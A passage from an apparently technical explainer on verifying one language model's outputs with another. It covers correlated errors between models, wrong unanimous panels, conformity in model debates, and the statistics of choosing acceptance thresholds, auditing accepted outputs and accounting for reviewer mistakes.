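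A more accurate verifier can still reduce shared errors, even if m is higher. Suppose a better verifier cuts joint failures from 4% of messages to 1%, while m, the share of joint failures that are shared errors, rises from 60% to 75%. Shared errors then fall from 2.4% of messages to 0.75%. But a company will underestimate how many errors get through if it assumes that an accurate verifier's remaining errors are independent of the producer's.

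Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Shared errors also distort estimates of the producer's accuracy. Kim and colleagues had some models judge others by counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it counted shared errors as right answers. It tended to underrate more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were mistaken. A retailer that reports its agreement rate as the producer's accuracy has the same problem.

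Models agree on some wrong answers because of the question itself. If almost everyone who gets a question wrong picks option B, two unrelated models that get it wrong will often match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. It reports that differences in how two models were made help predict how often they fail together. Of the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, it measures the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. In four example pairs, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%, so results for one pair of models are a poor guide to another.

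Models that differ in strictness may share fewer errors, because a strict checker and a lenient one tend to err in opposite directions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked whether AI agents' work met lists of requirements. The overlap between their sets of errors averaged only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. In coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps.

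### What more models can add

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated on five sets of questions. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different companies. Using a different model lowered the correlation, but changing the company as well lowered it only a little further.

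Liu also derived a formula for how often a whole panel gives the same wrong answer. Let M be the number of models, p each model's chance of being right on a given question, and s the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. Then

shared-error rate = sᴹ × average of (1 − p)ᴹ over all questions

For two models with an error rate of e and an error correlation of ρ, the average chance that both are wrong is e² + ρ × e × (1 − e). If e is 10%, ρ is 0.47 and s is 75%, two models share an error on 2.9% of questions. Under Liu's assumptions about how difficulty varies, four such models share one on 0.84%. If errors were uncorrelated, going from two models to four would cut the rate from 0.56% to 0.003%. Extra models still catch errors when failures are correlated, but they catch a smaller share, because a fourth model will probably get a question wrong if three others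 already have.

A version of the formula that allows for several popular wrong answers predicted the real rates on seven question sets to within 0.9 percentage points on average. To use it, a company must first measure accuracy and correlation on questions with known answers.

### How often are unanimous answers wrong?

Published figures range from under 1% to 79%, partly because the studies count different things. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer each medical question eight times. Liu asked four different models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, to answer once each. In the table, the last column is the product of the previous two:

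| Panel and questions | Unanimous | Wrong, of unanimous | Unanimous and wrong, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 7.9% |
| One model, medical part of MMLU-Pro | 59% | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| One model, MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12.3% |
| One model, MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% | 22.9% |
| Four models, GPQA (graduate science) | 13% | 23.1% | 3.0% |
| Four models, MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 48% | 29.8% | 14.3% |
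| Four models, MATH-500 (competition maths) | 85% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Liu reports only 6 unanimous errors on the 198 science questions, which looks much better than the medical results mainly because the panel rarely agreed. It was unanimous on only 26 questions, so nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers were marked wrong. Two of the six were in fact right, but the grading program hadn't recognised how the answers were written. Without them, 4 of 26 were wrong, or 15%, close to the 13.4% on MedQA.

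The remaining four errors came from shared habits or assumptions. In a chemistry question, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the answer in the key was per gram. In a physics question, they all linked an absorption line to hydrogen's radio signal, as is usual, but the answer in the key was a cold gas between the stars. In another, they all counted a particle's revolutions the same way and got 2,500 instead of 3,536. In the last, they all left out the same details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure.

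Competition mathematics, where wrong answers rarely match, produced far fewer shared errors. The table implies about two on MATH-500, but Liu's case study reports none in 530 mathematics problems.

The true share of wrong unanimous answers on the two multiple-choice sets may be lower than the panel's results suggest. The panel's most common answer was right on only 36.9% of the GPQA questions and 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Jev, the decision model described earlier, got 73% to 77% right on the same GPQA questions and about 86% on a sample from MMLU-Pro. A harder question format or more grading mistakes could explain the panel's lower scores.

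Even with the same model and method, a larger share of the answers that pass can be wrong when the questions are harder. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Jev each question eight times with the options in different orders. On 1,700 demanding questions, many of them about law, 37% to 38% of the answers that never changed were wrong, compared with 8% to 9% on the MMLU-Pro sample. A model consistently gives fewer right answers to harder questions, so wrong ones make up more of the answers that never change.

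The share of wrong answers that pass also depends on the model. On MedQA, 6.2% of unanimous answers were wrong for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model built for medical reasoning, less than half the rate for Qwen3-8B.

Some shared errors can't be fixed by choosing a better model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' most common answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

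Several of the questions that nearly every model missed depended on a document the models didn't have or a court ruling too recent for their training data. In others, the right option was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a more specific one. One question contained an error, an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A verifier is unlikely to catch an error caused by missing information unless it has that information.

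### When one wrong answer attracts most of the errors

High agreement is misleading only if most of the wrong answers are the same. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turned this into a test. Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Define

L = share of answers that are wrong ÷ share that give the most common wrong answer

L is 1 if all the wrong answers are the same, and 2 if they split evenly between two alternatives. Since the wrong answers can't make up more than 100% of the total, the most common one can't make up more than 1/L of the total, so any answer with a larger share must be right.

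When L is 2, for example, no wrong answer can have more than half of the total, so an answer with 60% must be right. When L is 1, a wrong answer can have the whole total, so even complete agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

Khanbayov and Kurban estimated L for three small open models that answered questions about charts. They drew each chart in eight styles that didn't change the data, so any change in the answer was the model's mistake. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L ranged from 1.33 to 1.50 across the models. These values correspond to thresholds of 75% and 67%.

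Those thresholds guarantee nothing for the roughly half of these questions whose L was below the median. A developer needs the right answers to calculate L, so it can only be calculated on test questions, and live questions may behave differently. With only eight answers per question, the observed share of the most common answer also tends to be higher than its true share.

Training a model on its own most common answers can make the problem worse. When Khanbayov and Kurban did this in the same study, the model's accuracy fell in all five runs. Their explanation is that this training rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right, so scattered errors become concentrated on one answer. A retailer could cause a similar problem by retraining its verifier on messages that passed the combined rule, because the missed errors among them would train the verifier to repeat the producer's mistakes.

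### What happens when models see each other's answers

In a debate, several models answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from different companies to judge whether programs were correct. They first judged alone and then debated for three rounds. The results for the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round were:

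| | Before debate | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 115 | 289 |
| Wrong majority verdicts | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong unanimous verdicts | 8 | 22 |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that were wrong | 7.0% | 7.6% |

Suppose a company accepted only unanimous verdicts. Before the debate, people would review 176 programs and catch 16 of the 24 errors. After the debate, they would review two and catch none of the 22 errors. The error rate among accepted programs would rise only from 7.0% to 7.6%, so a company watching only that figure might think the debate had saved 174 reviews with almost no downside.

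Almost all of the change came in the first round, when unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. To find out why, Shu repeated that round with different information, and compared the results on 280 programs:

| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|
| No other verdicts, only a request to look again | 84% |
| Random verdicts with standard reasons | 78% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 90% |
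| The real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

The judges were unanimous on 43% of these programs at the start, so most of the increase occurred even without contact between them. Asking a verifier to reconsider its answer may therefore remove useful disagreement, even if it never sees the producer's label.

The other judges' verdicts mainly affected which way a judge changed its own. In the full debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had seen. When the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% still did. Some models were much more easily swayed than others. After seeing the other judges' real verdicts, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its own and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%.

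Shu had to drop 309 of the 600 programs because some judges' responses were unreadable. The judges had disagreed on most of the dropped programs, so the results describe easier cases. A smaller test on mathematics showed the same pattern, with wrong unanimous answers rising from 1 to 7 out of 141.

In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debated 1,963 multiple-choice questions on which they had initially disagreed. After the debate, all three agreed on the same wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%).

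To keep the two labels independent, the verifier should label the item before it sees the producer's answer, and the rule should use that first label. Some verifiers can't work this way because their task is to judge a given answer. If such a verifier accepts many of the producer's errors, it may be lenient, or it may share the producer's blind spots. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, describes a test that helps to tell these causes apart. The test uses only answers known to be wrong and compares how often a model accepts its own with how often it accepts other models'. A lenient model accepts both often, while a model with blind spots accepts its own more often than other models'.

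### Searching for evidence against an answer

One way to catch a shared error is to look for evidence that the agreed answer is wrong. In the medical study, Wang, Wang and Yang did this in three steps:

1. The model wrote search queries for evidence against its unanimous answer.
2. The system used them to retrieve up to eight documents from a medical collection.
3. The model read the documents and answered eight more times, with instructions to change its answer only if the evidence justified it.

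Across three sets of questions, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers lost their majority, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones.

Right answers were much more common, though, so most flips could still replace a right answer with a wrong one. On MedQA, Qwen3-8B gave 746 unanimous answers, of which 100 were wrong. The check flipped 14 of the wrong answers and about 27 of the right ones. If the system adopted the new answers, it would lose about 27 right answers and gain at most 14.

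Sending flipped answers to a person makes better use of the check. Reviewers would catch 14 errors in about 41 reviews, or one error per 2.9 reviews, compared with one per 7.5 if they reviewed unanimous answers at random. But 86 errors would remain, and the error rate among the accepted answers would fall only from 13.4% to 12.2%. The check also took a median of 114 seconds per question, while producing the original answers took 72 seconds.

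The evidence caused most of the flips. The instruction to reconsider flipped none of the 746 answers when it came without documents, and irrelevant documents flipped 1.0% of the wrong ones. The effect also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B flipped 54.2% of its wrong answers but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

A stricter version also measured whether the model's eight explanations supported one another. When the system accepted only the best-scoring 55% of unanimous answers and sent the other 45% to a person, 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong.

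### Other ways to catch shared errors

A confidence threshold can catch many shared errors if the models remain unsure after they agree. In the debate among three models, Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the models stated and flagged unanimous answers with an average below 0.95. They also tried a method that lists every answer that is still plausible and flags a question if more than one remains:

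| Check on unanimous answers | Wrong answers caught | Right answers sent to review | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence below 0.95 | 465 of 586 | 920 of 3,434 | 3.0 |
| More than one plausible answer | 480 of 586 | 1,095 of 3,434 | 3.3 |

The threshold reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 14.6% to 4.6%, but it required reviewing about a third of all unanimous answers.

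The second method's results varied widely by subject. In law, it caught 97.5% of the wrong answers but also sent 95.9% of the right ones to review, so people would have had to read almost everything. In mathematics, it flagged only 0.6% of the right answers but caught 4 of 35 wrong ones. The models were confident about most of their shared mistakes in mathematics, and a confidence check can't find such errors.

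Making the two systems work in different ways can reduce the errors they share. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programs into precise logical statements. When two statements in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of cases on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. With two different languages, these rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Changing the language therefore cut matching errors by about an eighth on the first set and two-fifths on the second, even though the same models wrote both statements.

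A check that uses another kind of evidence may fail on different items. In the programming study, Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of its test cases. Running a program can miss a bug that those cases don't trigger, but the result doesn't depend on how correct the code looks. Before the debate, this replacement changed the majority verdict on two programs, correctly both times. After one round of debate, it changed none, although two verdicts were still close enough for a single vote to change them. From the second round on, no verdict was that close.

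## How should the threshold be set, and what can be guaranteed?

The right threshold depends partly on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose a review costs the retailer $2, a missed error costs $100, and reviewers always find the right category. If a label has a probability e of being wrong, accepting it costs 100 × e dollars on average. The retailer should therefore accept it when

e × cost of a missed error < cost of a review

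which means when e is below 2 ÷ 100, or 2%. If a missed error cost only $20, the limit would be 10%. Real reviewers make mistakes too, which makes a review worth less and raises the limit.

This is Chow's 1970 rejection rule with costs in dollars, and here it accepts any label with more than a 98% chance of being right.

Setting τ at 0.98 works only if the score is calibrated. If messages with a confidence of 0.98 are right 90% of the time, accepting one costs $10 on average, five times as much as reviewing it.

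Even a calibrated verifier's confidence can differ from the share of matching labels that are right, because it doesn't take the producer's label into account. Suppose the verifier has a confidence of 0.95 on 1,000 messages and is right on 950 of them. The producer agrees on 900 of those 950 and gives the same wrong label on 10 of the other 50. Of the 910 matching labels, 1.1% are wrong, so they meet the 2% limit, although a threshold of 0.98 would send them all to a person. If the producer had shared 40 of the 50 errors, 4.3% of the matching labels would be wrong, which is over the limit. The retailer therefore needs to measure the error rate among matching labels at each level of confidence, which requires messages with known answers.

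The 2% limit also applies to each message, not to the average of the accepted set. Suppose the rule accepts 900 messages with a 1% chance of error and 100 with a 10% chance. The average is 1.9%, which is below the limit, but reviewing the 100 riskier messages would cost $200 and prevent about $1,000 worth of errors.

Some businesses have a fixed number of reviewers instead. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) considers yes/no decisions with calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. If an item has a probability p of being a "yes", a review prevents an error with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Reviewers therefore get the most right answers by starting with the items whose p is closest to 0.5. The retailer can likewise rank messages by their chance of error and have staff review from the top until they run out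 of time. If the last message they reach still has a 10% chance of being wrong, another $2 review would save $10 on average, so it would pay to add staff.

Costs can be hard to estimate, though. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. Its method instead lets the user choose a target error rate for the accepted set, then looks for the threshold that accepts the most predictions while meeting that target.

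### Choosing a threshold from labelled messages

With a target in hand, the retailer can choose a threshold in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent messages that neither system trained on.
2. Run both systems on the sample and apply the combined rule at several values of τ.
3. Have people find the right category for the accepted messages, and at each τ count the accepted messages, n, and the errors among them, k.
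4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at each τ.
5. Keep the lowest τ whose bound meets the target.

People need to label only the messages that pass at the lowest τ under consideration, since the others never enter the counts. Estimating the miss rate would require labelling the rest too.

The fourth step is necessary because a low error count may be luck. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the largest error rate r that satisfies

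P(at most k errors in n messages, if the error rate is r) ≥ δ

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, or 0.05 for 95% confidence. If there are no errors, the probability on the left is (1 − r)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1%, it is 5.004% with 298 messages and 4.95% with 299. The retailer therefore needs 299 accepted messages without a single error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Every error raises the number:

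| Errors found | Accepted messages needed to show an error rate below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 313 | 628 |

Two errors in 628 messages is an observed rate of 0.3%, but this only just shows that the true rate is below 1%. In the harder inbox, the combined rule accepted 642 messages with 12 errors, a rate of 1.9%. The upper bound on the true rate is 3.0%, so the test was too small to show that the rule meets a 2% target.

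Suppose the retailer draws a new sample of 2,000 messages and sets a target of 2%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 900 | 7 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 1,100 | 12 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.80 | 1,300 | 19 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 1,400 | 26 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The retailer would choose a threshold of 0.70 and accept 70% of its messages if it went by the observed error. Using the 95% bound instead would raise the threshold to 0.90 and lower the share accepted to 55%. The retailer would accept 15 percentage points fewer messages in order to be reasonably sure about the error, and a larger sample would reduce that difference.

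### Allowing for luck

Choosing a threshold by its observed error fails surprisingly often. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had language models judge which of two summaries people would prefer. The models could decline to judge a pair, and the target was to match the majority of human annotators on at least 90% of the pairs they did judge. The researchers split their data at random 1,000 times, each time choosing thresholds on 500 examples and testing them on others:

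| How the threshold was chosen | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0.90, as if GPT-4's confidence were calibrated | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Lowest with an observed error below 10%, GPT-4 | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Based on upper bounds, three models in a cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second method picks the loosest threshold that appears to pass, so the true error is about as likely to be above the target as below it. The third method's success rate was close to the 90% confidence level that Jung and colleagues had set. Its coverage isn't directly comparable because it also passed difficult pairs from small models to larger ones.

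For the same reason, a threshold looks better than it is on the data used to choose it. If the retailer picks 0.70 because its observed error is 1.9%, some of that result is probably luck, and the error on new messages will tend to be higher. It is more honest to report the upper bound, or the observed error on a second sample that wasn't used to choose the threshold.

Upper bounds also need a correction when there are many thresholds to choose from. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with five thresholds, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each of the five needs a 99% bound. In the table, the upper bound for the 0.90 threshold then rises to 2.1%, narrowly over the limit, and the retailer must use 0.95, which accepts only 45% of messages.

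Geifman and El-Yaniv made this correction smaller by using a binary search. Their method tests a threshold in the middle of the range, moves to the looser half if the bound meets the target or to the stricter half if it doesn't, and repeats. With 5,000 labelled pictures, the search takes 13 steps, so the method divides δ by 13 instead of by thousands of possible thresholds. They tested it on a classifier that was wrong on 6.5% of small pictures in ten categories. With a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, the method accepted 78.6% of the test pictures, of which 0.92% were wrong. On a harder set with 100 categories and a target of 2%, it accepted only 21%.

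*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Each test approves a threshold τ if it rejects the hypothesis that the true error exceeds the target. One of the paper's procedures, fixed-sequence testing, does not require dividing δ among the thresholds. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the errors, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure cannot approve any bad threshold without first approving the earliest bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. The retailer could then use the 95% column, keep τ = 0.90 and accept 55% of its messages.

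The first threshold tested has to accept enough messages to be able to pass. If the retailer began at 0.999 and that threshold accepted only 80 messages, the bound would be 3.7% even with no errors, and the procedure would stop there without approving any threshold. The retailer can use unlabelled logs from earlier weeks to estimate how many messages each threshold accepts, then start with one that accepts at least 149. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that starts from several thresholds and divides δ among them.

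*Learn then Test* can also enforce more than one limit. The retailer could require an error rate below 2% among accepted outputs and a miss rate below 20%, and approve only thresholds that pass both tests. It could also test combinations of settings, such as a separate threshold for each category, as long as it corrected for the number of combinations tested.

### What newer methods add

Several methods apply the same approach to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper bound at each threshold and keeps the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a language-model judge a second way to evaluate cases it is uncertain about. It calibrates two thresholds together so that the bound covers all accepted verdicts. It also accepts more verdicts than a judge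 that abstains as soon as it is uncertain.

Other methods guarantee an average instead. If many companies followed the same procedure, each with its own random sample, a guarantee with 95% confidence would mean that at most about 5% of them ended up with a true error above the target. An average guarantee with a 2% target would allow half of them to have an error of 1% and the other half 3%. The average guarantee usually allows higher coverage, but it gives less protection to a company with an unlucky sample. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such guarantees address different questions and can't simply be ranked by strength.

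An average guarantee is hard to prove because the error rate among accepted outputs can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos solved this by measuring how much the procedure's result changes when one labelled item is added or removed. If the change is small, the average error on new items can't be far above the target. In a test with 1,000 labelled photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated allowance for this change was 0.6 percentage points, which means aiming for an error of 9.4% instead of 10%. Accuracy was just below 90% without the allowance and slightly above 90% with it. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative. The allowance is estimated from the sample, and Angelopoulos notes that the estimate has not yet been proved reliable.

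*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) offers a different guarantee. For each accepted item, the method gives a list of likely labels and limits how often the list omits the right one. Such guarantees assume that new items are statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones. Xu, Guo and Wei point out that if only the labelled items determine the cut-off, selection can make the accepted new items differ statistically from the accepted labelled ones. One version of the method restores interchangeability by including the new item when it calculates the cut-off, which means recalculating for every item. For a limit of 1%, it needs at least 99 accepted items in the labelled sample, about a third of the 299 needed for 95% confidence.

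### What a guarantee covers

| Method | What it limits | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Accepted-set error | Within the target, with a chosen confidence |
| *Learn then Test* | One or more error rates | All within their targets, with a chosen confidence |
| Jung and colleagues | Disagreement with people on the pairs the models judge | Within the target, with a chosen confidence |
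| Angelopoulos | Accepted-set error | Within the target on average, after an allowance |
| Xu and colleagues | How often an accepted item's list omits the right label | On average or with high probability, depending on the version |

All of these guarantees apply to error rates over future items that resemble the labelled sample, not to single outputs. A message accepted with a confidence of 0.91 may have a 10% chance of being wrong even if the accepted set as a whole meets a 2% target. The guarantees also don't fix the number of errors on a given day. With a true error rate of 2%, 25 errors among 1,000 messages accepted in a day would be unremarkable.

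The guarantee doesn't cover individual subgroups either, unless the method tests them separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 accepted messages are in English, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 100 are in Welsh, with an error rate of 12%. The overall error rate is 1.65%, which is within the target. If the Welsh share of accepted messages rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 3.95%, even though neither system has changed and each group's error rate is the same.

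Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that after a moderate shift in the mix of questions, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. They instead set a threshold for each group and divided δ by the number of groups. On a set of school science questions, this removed the violations for the two more accurate of three models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the method mostly declined to answer or still left some excess error.

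Guarantees for every group also take more labels. With five groups and 95% confidence overall, each group's bound must hold with 99% confidence. Showing that a group's error rate is below 1% then takes 459 accepted messages with no errors, or 2,295 across all five groups. A single guarantee on the whole accepted set takes 299.

### Targets that no threshold can meet

Some targets are out of reach because the producer makes too many errors for the reviews available. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a minimum that applies to any rule, however good its scores. If μ is the producer's error rate and α is the target, then

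deferral rate ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

The best possible rule would defer only wrong outputs. If the model's error rate is μ and the rule defers a share d of all outputs, the error rate among accepted outputs is (μ − d)/(1 − d). Keeping this at or below the target α requires d ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α). For a target of 10%, a 72-billion-parameter model with a 24% error rate at finding names in text would have to defer at least 15.6% of its outputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate would have to defer at least 35.6%.

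In the retailer's harder inbox, where the producer is wrong on 10% of messages, a 2% error target requires deferring at least 8.2% of all messages, even if every deferred label is wrong. No threshold or verifier could meet that target while deferring only 5%, so a manager who wants both needs a better producer. Real verifiers also defer many right labels, so the deferral rate needed is usually much higher. The combined rule deferred 35.8% of messages to reach an observed error of 1.9%.

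A target may also be impossible to meet because the verifier accepts too many errors with the highest confidence, like the nine that the retailer's rule still missed at τ = 0.99. A different verifier might help if it made different mistakes.

In other cases, a suitable threshold may exist but the sample is too small to prove it. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 small open models on two sets of questions, using 200 labelled questions from each set to choose thresholds. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set received an approved threshold at a target of 20%, and none did at 10%.

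One of the rejected models, Qwen2.5-14B, was wrong on 8.2% of the science questions in the final test. At that rate it would make about 16 errors in 200 questions, which gives a 95% upper bound on its error rate of about 12%, even before any correction for trying many thresholds. With more labels, it could well have passed. Gemma3-12B was wrong on 10.8% of the same questions, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, barely better than chance. Even with unlimited labels, probably no confidence threshold would bring its error rate far below 10%.

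In all these cases, a method with a guarantee should return no threshold, and people should review every output until a threshold can meet the guarantee. Software that always returns its best available threshold hides the fact that none does.

### Checking accepted outputs after launch

Once the rule is running, reviewers see only the outputs it defers, so they can count the errors they catch but not the ones the rule accepts. On the retailer's first invented day, the producer made 400 errors, of which reviewers caught 280 and the rule missed 120. Suppose the verifier starts to make more of the same mistakes as the producer, so that reviewers catch 200 errors and the rule misses 200. Because reviewers find fewer errors, the manager may conclude that the producer has improved, even though it still makes 400.

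The remedy is to also send a random sample of accepted outputs to a person. The sample must be random because staff who choose which messages to check, or wait for customers to complain, will find some kinds of error more easily than others. If 8,000 messages are accepted each day, checking 1% takes 80 reviews a day. If the true error rate is 1.5%, a month of this produces about 36 errors in 2,400 messages and an upper bound of just under 2%. A small daily audit can therefore confirm a 2% target, but it takes time, since after five days, with 6 errors in 400 messages, the bound would still be 2.9%.

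*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how much an accuracy estimate depends on choosing the checked outputs at random. Suppose a person checks 200 of 1,000 outputs and finds 190 right. If nothing is known about how the 200 were chosen, the other 800 could all be wrong or all be right, so the overall accuracy could be anything from 19% to 99%. Random selection makes such extremes very unlikely.

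An audit can look harder at riskier messages and still give a fair estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* divides outputs into bands by confidence, draws a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the band. Suppose 2,000 of the retailer's accepted messages are just above the threshold and 6,000 are well above it. Staff check 200 from each band and find 8 errors in the lower band and 1 in the higher. The estimated error rate is

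(2,000 × 8 ÷ 200 + 6,000 × 1 ÷ 200) ÷ 8,000 = 1.4%

Dividing the 9 errors by the 400 checks would give 2.3%, which is too high because half of the checks came from the riskier quarter of the messages. The scores don't need to be calibrated because they only determine the bands. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* uses audits to keep the error rate at a target, again without assuming that confidence is calibrated. In tests on two text tasks and two sets of photographs, error rates generally stayed close to the target, though the most efficient version exceeded it somewhat on one set of photographs.

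Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the retailer runs a separate test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one in a year, even if nothing changes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses statistical tests that remain valid however often someone looks at the results, so the auditor can add labels as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. The method can also use earlier labels to predict where a system performs badly and direct more checks there.

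### When to choose the threshold again

A guarantee holds only while new items resemble the labelled sample and both systems stay the same. If the retailer replaces the producer, the new one may share more of the verifier's errors, even if the verifier and its scores don't change. If it replaces the verifier, the same τ can filter items very differently, as the comparison of Claude Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.6 Luna showed. A new model version from the same supplier counts as a replacement, and so does a new prompt. Salem and colleagues found that changing a prompt could invalidate their guarantees and that choosing the thresholds again could restore them.

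Changes in the inputs are harder to notice because they can happen without any action by the company, such as when customers start writing about a new product. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on science questions to questions about common misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Smaller changes may be harmless. When Jung and colleagues chose thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, the system still met its target in more than 90% of runs. The proof didn't cover that case, so they had to test it to find out.

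Some warning signs require no labels. A sudden change in coverage, the agreement rate or the spread of confidence scores is a good reason to check more accepted messages. But stable figures don't rule out a rise in errors, because the two systems can agree just as often while a larger share of their matching labels is wrong.

If only a model has changed, the retailer can avoid most of the labelling work. The correct categories for its old messages are the same, so it can run the new model on the same sample and repeat the calculation, with new labels only for messages that the old rule never accepted. It shouldn't reuse the sample many times, because choosing among a series of models by their results on it would again favour those that did well by chance. If the inputs have changed, the old labels are less useful and the retailer needs a new sample. Until that is ready, it can send all messages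 of the new kind to people.

For inputs that change gradually, Angelopoulos and Bates describe keeping only a recent window of labelled items or giving older ones less weight. Both methods make the sample more relevant but effectively smaller. If each item has 99% of the weight of the next newer one, even a very long history is equivalent to only about 199 equally weighted items. As a rough guide, a sample of that size with no errors can support a target of 2%, but not 1%.

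## What happens to the outputs sent to human review?

Most of the examples so far have assumed that reviewers correct every wrong label. Real reviewers overlook some wrong labels, and they spoil some right ones by changing them. The errors left in the whole system are therefore

total errors = missed errors + overlooked errors + spoiled labels

Suppose the retailer's staff overlook 10% of the wrong labels they review and spoil 2% of the right ones. On the harder inbox of 1,000 messages, these errors would remain on average:

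| Rule | Reviews | Missed | Overlooked | Spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Agreement only | 160 | 30 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 38.8 |
| Combined rule, τ = 0.90 | 358 | 12 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 26.2 |
| Combined rule, τ = 0.99 | 691 | 9 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 30.1 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 28.0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces missed errors from 12 to 9 but leaves more wrong labels after review. Staff receive 3 extra wrong labels and 330 extra right ones. On average, they correct 2.7 of the wrong labels but make 6.6 of the right ones wrong.

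### When a review does more harm than good

Let e be the chance that a label is wrong, o the share of wrong labels that reviewers overlook, and s the share of right labels that they spoil. A review removes an error with probability e × (1 − o) and adds one with probability (1 − e) × s. It therefore reduces errors only when

e > s ÷ (1 − o + s)

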